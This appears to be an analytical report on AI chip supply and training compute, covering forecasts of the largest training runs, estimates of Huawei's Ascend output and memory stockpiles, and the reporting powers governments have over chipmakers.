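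An annual average can also hide a large training run. If OpenAI normally used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and training, then raised this to 80% for one month, it would have about 1.4 million available for training that month. The average for the year would rise only from 50% to 52.5%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary error in the spending figures.

Knowing what a site is for doesn't show how many chips a single training run will use. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use it to train advanced models. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. An observer who assumed the run was as large as the cluster would have overestimated it by a factor of three.

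## Forecasts from fabrication limits to the largest training run

Estimates of chip supply also put a limit on how large a training run can be. A forecaster works out how many chips the factories will make, guesses what share one developer will hold, and calculates how many operations those chips could perform in a few months:

Training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

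Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format. If a developer runs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the result is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The formula gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

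A forecaster can also start from factory output. In the earlier example, 10,000 packaging wafers yielded 155,000 B200s, or 350,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. In late 2025, the world's packaging plants could process that many wafers in four or five days.

Even with an exact chip count, estimates of training compute vary widely with utilisation, run length and number format. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilisation for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allowed for runs of two to nine months. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's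 peak speed. Depending on these choices, the same 100,000 H100s could perform from 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (15% utilisation, 60 days, 16-bit) to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP (40%, 270 days, 8-bit).

Training compute can grow without extra chips if training runs last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, a trend that may end around 2027.

### Why real runs fall far below the ceiling

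In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP is more than a hundred times higher, mainly because it is calculated as if one developer had every chip in the world. The table narrows the estimate using the earlier figures for OpenAI, with a 90-day run and 40% utilisation throughout.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
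|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Those already running, on the higher estimate | 16 million | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| The half that OpenAI used for research and training | 870,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A tenth of that half, for final training runs | 87,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The last row uses a ratio from 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu report that only about $500 million of this went on the final runs that produced released models. They found similar shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%), which had published their spending before listing on the stock market. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

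A developer can spread its final runs unevenly over the year. If OpenAI had put a year's allotment into one 90-day run, that run would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's total lies between that figure and the one in the last row of the table.

The number of chips in the world would have been the same if xAI had made Grok 4 ten times larger or never trained it, so an observer who knows only the ceiling can't tell these cases apart. The formula is more useful for ruling out training runs that a developer has too few chips to finish in time. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, so a developer with 20,000 would need about two years.

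World supply may become a better guide to the largest training run if a few developers take most of it. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than world supply.

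### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For chips, it estimated TSMC's capacity for advanced logic at 100,000–330,000 wafers per month, growing by 5–20% a year. That gave 10–37 million wafers in total by 2030, about a fifth of them for data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited more by packaging and HBM than by wafer capacity.

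It then assumed that one developer would hold 10–40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The study made similar estimates for other constraints:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
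| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would probably run short before chips did.

The figure of 100 million appears twice in the study with different meanings. In the median forecast, it is the number of H100-equivalents that one developer could train on. Elsewhere, it is the world production needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if one developer gets a fifth of the chips and trains on all 20 million. If a developer had 20% of the world's chips and used 80% of them for training, the median forecast would require a world total of 625 million H100-equivalents. To reach that total by the end of 2030, the stock would have to double every year from its level at the end of 2025.

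The study's compute estimate for 20 million H100-equivalents is also about three times that of the example at the start of this section. Using 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, and a run of about 145 days instead of 90 would explain the rest.

So far, the study's near-term figures have mostly been too low. It cited projections that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI's later sales estimates total 2.67 million, although they include the H200. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have raised capacity from about 34,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 at the end of 2026. Most recent estimates for that date are between 106,000 and 140,000. Capacity has therefore nearly doubled each year, close to the top of Epoch AI's range.

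The study's choice of bottlenecks was accurate through 2025 but is less so for 2026, when advanced logic also became scarce. The study mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's most advanced processes but left this out of its main forecast.

### The forecast published with AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the computing power that would be available. He expected chip output to grow 1.65-fold a year and performance for a given chip area 1.35-fold, or about 2.25-fold together. He based the first rate on his expectation that suppliers would double both packaging and memory capacity every year, which he then reduced by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

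The table compares his figures for the world stock with Epoch AI's later estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Dean's figure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 sold, of which 12–16 running |
| 2026 | 40 | About 53 sold, if recent growth continued |
| 2027 | 100 | |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was only 10% below the number sold, partly because two errors offset each other. He started from a higher stock for 2024 than Epoch AI's estimates imply, but expected it to roughly double in 2025, when it tripled. His figure of 18 million was slightly too high if "available" means running in a data centre. Dean also defines an H100-equivalent differently, multiplying a chip's speed by the width of the numbers it processes, but Epoch AI says the choice makes little difference for most chips.

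The figure of 53 million for 2026 is extrapolated from Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that rate they would sell 33 million in 2026. Dean's figure of 40 million would require them to sell only 20 million. Epoch AI saw weak signs of a slowdown, but sales that low look unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

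Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less consistently accurate. He forecast that the leading developer would have 9% of the 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million, which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI. But he expected xAI to add 1.3 million in 2025, based on its announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers. That would have brought xAI to about 1.5 million, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is around 0.6 million.

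### Why the predicted runs can't be checked

Dean also predicted the size of the leading developer's training runs: 10²⁷ FLOP for one ending in May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ for one ending in February 2026, and 2 × 10²⁸ for one ending in March 2027. The second can be roughly reproduced from his other figures:

18 million × 9% × 40% for training ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 utilisation × 21 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

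The world stock in this calculation is an informed forecast, but Dean describes the 40% for training as a best guess. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used half the compute Dean had expected for the run ending that May.

No research institute appears to have published an estimate of the training compute of a closed frontier model from 2026, so Dean's second and third predictions remain untested. Two discussions on the forum LessWrong suggest a figure for Anthropic's Mythos. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a calculation that 300 megawatts of computing, enough for about 200,000 H100s, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure. But the 300 megawatts is a guess about how much of its capacity a developer would use, so testing a supply forecast against this figure would mean comparing one supply calculation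 with another.

Estimates for earlier closed models are often weak as well. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and labels the figure "Speculative". The figure is based largely on comparisons with other Anthropic models, whose compute is also estimated.

Spending could provide a more independent check. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars using the hourly price of renting a GPU, and the same formula can convert dollars into FLOP. At the midpoints of their assumptions, the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶. Denain and Wu hope that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will disclose more about their computing costs when they go public.

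### Power and connections between sites

Chips can't train models without electricity, so an upper limit based on factory output can be too high even if the chip count is right. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 17 gigawatts, nearly nine times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

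The study projected that the United States would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, with a third of that, about 10 gigawatts, going to the largest developer. That now looks cautious, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its own capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, three years earlier. However, OpenAI's figure is a plan, and much of that power will serve users rather than train models.

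A developer with enough chips and power may still be unable to use them all in one training run if they are spread across too many sites. Dean doubted that OpenAI could have trained on much more than 100,000 H100s at once in 2024, because it rented from at least three companies and the sites probably weren't connected well enough. Chips at different sites have to exchange updates to the model after each batch of training data. Epoch AI calculated that each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds with one current network switch at each site, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It expected more and faster switches to raise the limit to at least 3 × 10²⁹ by 2030, at a small cost compared with that of the chips.

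### Algorithmic efficiency

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so even an observer who knew the exact size of a training run wouldn't know how good the model was. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is right, Grok 4 used more than three times as much compute. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had found, many of them through the experiments that use most research compute.

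One such improvement is sparsity, which means that a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* compares a 2026 model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a possible 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸, about 15 times as much. A forecast based only on chip counts would include just this 15-fold increase. Greater sparsity could double the benefit, making the later run equivalent to 30 times the compute. But the 2028 model would have too little training data, which might reduce the gain to about 20 times.

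Hardware counts can also understate how much useful work models do after training. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Inference also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

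## China, where the makers do not publish their output

Most of the estimates so far start from companies that publish detailed accounts. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has no listed shares and doesn't disclose how many Ascend accelerators it makes. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes processor dies for Huawei, and CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of DRAM, is Huawei's most promising domestic source of memory. Outsiders have had to estimate output from factory capacity, memory supply, dismantled chips and anonymous reports, and their totals for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

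Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is much easier to track because it is listed in Shanghai. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that about 7,200 of these were cheap chips meant for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, these equal about 29,000 H100s. Huawei does not publish the figures needed for the same calculation.

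### Estimates for 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. In September, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put shipments at 805,000. Epoch AI has collected these and other estimates. They cover two chips, the 910B and the newer 910C, which has two processor dies instead of one.

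| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | At most 200,000 | "Production capacity", with no working published |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | Press report, 910C only |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | Bank estimate, known from the press |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | Dies from SMIC and TSMC, limited by memory |
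| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | Synthesis of the others |

The last two totals aren't independent, because Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C.

Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, but this does not fit the other evidence well. CXMT had shipped very little HBM by then, so a count of wholly Chinese chips should have been close to zero. If only the processor had to be made in China, the count should have been much higher than 200,000, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

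Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and that he warned them against a "false sense of security". His department may have had intelligence that outsiders lack, but it hasn't explained the number. The figure of 805,000 can at least be checked against the supply of parts.

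### What teardowns and stockpiles added

Teardowns provided the most useful physical evidence. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* summarises an examination by the research firm TechInsights, which found TSMC-made dies in Huawei's 910C, along with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls. The restricted parts had reached Huawei through intermediaries.

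The discovery of TSMC dies in teardowns of Huawei's AI chips changed how analysts read production figures. Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans, carried in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, describes the 910 series as a product of SMIC's 7 nm technology. Both accounts can be true, because Huawei used two foundries, but an analyst who didn't know about the TSMC dies would have credited SMIC with chips it never made. A teardown of a few chips can't show what share each foundry made.

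Because Chinese chipmakers do not publish their output, analysts estimate their stockpiles. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's supply of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's production, says that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. The two figures are roughly consistent. If a wafer cost about $10,000, Huawei got about 50,000 wafers. Each holds around 80 dies of the 910C's size, for a total of about 4 million. A supply of 2.9 million usable dies would mean a yield of about 73%, which is believable for a mature TSMC process.

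Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The total includes the 7 million that Samsung shipped just before US controls took effect, an amount consistent with the unexplained remainder in Epoch AI's HBM accounts.

Making 805,000 Ascend chips in the mix Patel and colleagues give would take about 1.5 million dies and 5.8 million HBM stacks, before losses. Huawei's stockpiles of foreign parts alone could have covered both. Huawei could therefore have made 805,000 chips, but these figures don't show that it did.

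Epoch AI then calculates what was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, so production in late 2024 and 2025 needed about 6.1 million, or 7.6 million if a fifth of packages failed:

10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks

2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

If Huawei had received 90% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would have been enough for about 410,000 chips.

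### Why SMIC's capacity gives such a wide range

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers per month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. They assume that Ascend takes 20,000 at most. Phone processors take up capacity on the same lines. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023, according to a rare company figure reported in the state newspaper Global Times (*Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*). Making that many chips would have taken an average of 8,000–12,000 wafers per month, assuming the die size Epoch AI gives for a recent Kirin and yields of 50–70%. SMIC should therefore have had capacity for Ascend as well.

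Yield is the much larger uncertainty. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls very quickly as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137 mm² Kirin dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same process would. The table applies the same rule to the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and to Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm² each.

| If this share of phone dies work | 910C dies that work | 910Cs per wafer | 950 dies that work | 950s per wafer |
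|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18% | 7 | 35% | 25 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.4 | 13% | 9 |

At 20,000 wafers per month, SMIC could make dies for 1.7 million 910Cs a year in the better case and about 330,000 in the worse one. Real yields for large dies are probably higher than these cases assume, because designers can switch off faulty sections and still sell the chip. But an analyst who knew SMIC's exact wafer count could still be wrong about Ascend output by several times. The table also shows why Huawei shrank its dies for the 950.

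Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months at TSMC. At that rate, most wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 would become chips in 2027.

### Estimates for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 chips to more than 5 million, mostly because forecasters made different assumptions about memory.

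| Estimate for 2026 | Number | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | CXMT makes 2 million HBM stacks |
| Patel and colleagues, if memory were plentiful | Over 5 million 910Cs | Only processor dies limit output |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all | Huawei meets its target |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | Huawei draws on four sources of memory |

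The Bloomberg figure of 1.6 million, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, counts dies rather than chips. If every chip contains two dies, that makes 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's total.

Epoch AI reaches its estimate of 1.5 million by matching each version of the chip to the memory it can use. The last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's performance figures, about 0.8 H100-equivalents for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

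| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The figure in the 910C row is higher than the 280,000 calculated earlier because Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory met part of the demand in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

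Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to the 250,000–300,000 estimated by Patel and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI's chips would use about a million HBM stacks, only half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make, but a 950DT needs four stacks, half as many as a 910C. Epoch AI also treats the forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Those two assumptions alone cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

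The larger disagreement is about slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR for the part of inference that depends least on memory speed, when a model reads a prompt before answering. If Epoch AI is right, that chip accounts for half of Huawei's units in 2026.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and Huawei may miss that target. Revenue is another rough check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects to earn $12 billion. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is an average of $8,000 each, close to the $8,500 that Epoch AI calculates for Cambricon's less powerful chip in 2025. That price is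 low but possible. At an average of $16,000, the same revenue would mean only 750,000 chips.

In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a much lower estimate from IFP, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1–2% of American production. One B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, so the top of that range is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. The choice of unit explains a little of the gap, because a B300 has about five times the computing power of Huawei's 950 in 8-bit numbers and nearly seven times in 4-bit numbers. A count based on 4-bit performance therefore makes Huawei's output look smaller.

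Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei will produce less than 4% of that amount. Huawei's share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

### Tool purchases and satellite images

A chipmaker must buy equipment before it can produce chips, and China imports much of the equipment it uses. Customs records and the accounts of foreign toolmakers therefore give early evidence of expansion. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also suspect that Chinese companies diverted more than $30 billion of imported tools from their stated destinations. If so, the diverted tools were worth over four times Huawei's estimated spending for 2024, and any forecast based only on SMIC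 would be too low.

Customs data show the value and type of equipment that enters China, but not which factory installs it or when. Chinese companies have ordered years' worth of tools in advance when they expected new export controls, so a jump in imports may reflect stockpiling that won't lead to new production for some time.

Toolmakers' accounts can be more specific. Besi, a Dutch company, sells machines that bond one die directly on top of another. Huawei needs such machines for its plan to stack processors. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers' share of Besi's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the final quarter. Makers of memory and other chips also buy such machines, so the rise may have little to do with Ascend.

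In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of new chip plants in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. Some of the tools might be going there. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that plants they believe Huawei owns and operates could produce more than SMIC by 2026. The images can't confirm that forecast, because it also depends on installed tools and working processes. An estimate that leaves these plants out may miss real capacity, but they may still be several years from full output.

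### The EUV prototype

China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so it has been trying to build its own. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, as part of a roughly six-year-old government programme. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI also doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be available before 2030 and expects SMIC to remain at processes of roughly 5–7 nm until then.

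The prototype adds nothing to current chip output. It matters for monitoring because a large national programme ran for years, and a finished machine existed for most of a year, before the public learned much about either. Foreign governments may have known earlier. Company accounts and teardowns couldn't have revealed the machine, because it earned no revenue and made no chips, and satellite images can't show the inside of a laboratory. Reuters learned about it from people who knew the project.

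Large-scale production would be much harder to hide. SMIC would need many such machines and a steady supply of parts for them. Chips with denser circuits than its current process allows would eventually appear in phones that anyone can buy and take apart.

### Chinese memory in late 2026

CXMT has grown quickly in ordinary memory but lags SK Hynix in HBM. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). In October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that the company planned to begin making HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although only 20–30% of its output worked. CNews, citing Reuters, puts SK Hynix's yield at about 70% and says CXMT's HBM3E performs more like the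 previous generation.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but doesn't name the memory's manufacturer. Tom's Hardware had earlier described this memory as a joint development with CXMT. If Downing is right about volume, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high, or some of those chips may use memory from elsewhere.

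Price increases suggest that the shortage is real. CNews reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026, when they were paying more for HBM than foreign competitors were.

### Permitted Nvidia sales

Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Shipments can't exceed half the number that go to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and didn't explain why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China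 despite US approval*).

Epoch AI estimates that a Hopper chip cost $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, so $2.4 billion would buy 80,000–110,000 chips. This fits with Washington's approval of ten buyers and a Reuters report, relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At the same prices, these chips would be worth at least $13 billion, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as licensed sales to China in that quarter. If Beijing let them in, China would gain about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

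### Small share or low estimates

There is good evidence that export controls have held down China's production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those would supply about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of actual output. Patel and colleagues also report that Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC, which suggests that memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it can only use Chinese HBM.

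There is also good evidence that outsiders have underestimated China. The official figure for 2025 was about a quarter of what most analysts now accept. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. They also forecast that CXMT would process 257,000 wafers per month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. Newer SemiAnalysis figures, which Epoch AI uses, imply about 350,000 for 2026, and Morgan Stanley thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 by 2028.

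Both readings can be right, because the errors in estimates of Huawei's output have been large relative to that output but small relative to Nvidia's. If Huawei's 2026 output were twice Epoch AI's estimate, it would still produce less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia. To reach 20%, it would have to make more than five times as many chips as Epoch AI estimates.

The conclusion is less clear for the computing power that Chinese companies can use, which is often what policymakers care about. According to ServerNews, IFP estimates it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027. This includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents rented from foreign clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves both out, which is one reason its figure for Chinese customers at the end of 2025 was only 1.12 million. IFP expects US-designed chips to provide about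 65% of the 2027 total, so counting only the output of Chinese factories would miss most of it.

According to reports cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the White House decided to allow H200 sales after considering a finding that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Huawei's system uses 384 chips to reach that performance, and the comparison doesn't show how many such systems Huawei can build. Eric Xu, who runs Huawei, has said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but also that the company can't meet demand even there (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*). Because Nvidia sells so little in China, Huawei could outsell it there with only modest output.

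### Evidence that would settle it

Taking apart several 950DTs bought at different times would show who makes their memory and processors. If all the HBM came from CXMT, that would support Epoch AI's account of Chinese supply. Korean memory made after 2024 would suggest more smuggling than analysts have assumed.

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, so its accounts may help, but only if it reports HBM separately. At 96 GB per chip and $15 per GB, the memory for 240,000 950DTs would cost about $350 million. That is less than 2% of CXMT's $17.8 billion revenue in the third quarter alone, which is too little to identify from total revenue.

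The number of installed systems gives a partial count of Huawei's chips. ServerNews reports that Huawei claims to have put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs into operation. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates, but it doesn't disprove the official figure for 2025, because Huawei may have made many of those chips in 2024 or 2026. Dated records of deliveries to large data centres would be much more useful.

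The best test of the memory estimates may come in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2026 and then to depend on CXMT, smuggling and slower memory. If production of Ascend chips with HBM then falls, the estimates were about right. If it keeps growing while CXMT's yields stay near 30%, Huawei must have a source of memory that outsiders have missed.

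## What governments can require companies to report

Analysts have to infer chip production from revenue, prices and press reports, while governments can ask the companies directly and in some cases punish a refusal. But the powers in the table exist mainly to keep chips out of China or to manage shortages, and none requires a foundry to report how many AI chips it makes for each customer. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department.

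| Instrument | Who reports what | To whom and how often | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US request of 2021 | Chipmakers: stocks, capacity, main customers. Buyers: shortages | Commerce Department, once | Closed; answers were voluntary |
| US foundry due-diligence rule | Foundries: chips sold for some designers | BIS, every quarter | In force; amended in November 2026 |
| US licences for H200-class chips to China | Exporters: US sales, supply, remote users | BIS, with each application | In force |
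| US remote-access rule | Exporters: chips sent to American companies in five countries | BIS, as a condition of shipping without a licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for chipmaking tools | Toolmakers: the tool, buyer and destination | The exporting country's government, with each application | In force in the US, Japan and the Netherlands |
| CHIPS Act awards | Subsidised chipmakers: progress, and planned expansion in China | Commerce Department, as each award requires | In force for existing awards |
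| EU Chips Act | Companies in the supply chain: capacity and disruptions | European Commission, on request | In force, but compulsory only in a declared crisis |

### The 2021 request to chipmakers

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked companies to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Issues Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks* (2021) traces the request to a supply-chain review that President Biden had ordered. The department asked chipmakers about their inventories, current capacity and expansion plans. According to Park's *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*, it also asked them to name their top three customers for each product and estimate each one's share of sales. If TSMC answered those questions about CoWoS today, the department would know whether Nvidia takes closer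 to 60% or 70% of the capacity.

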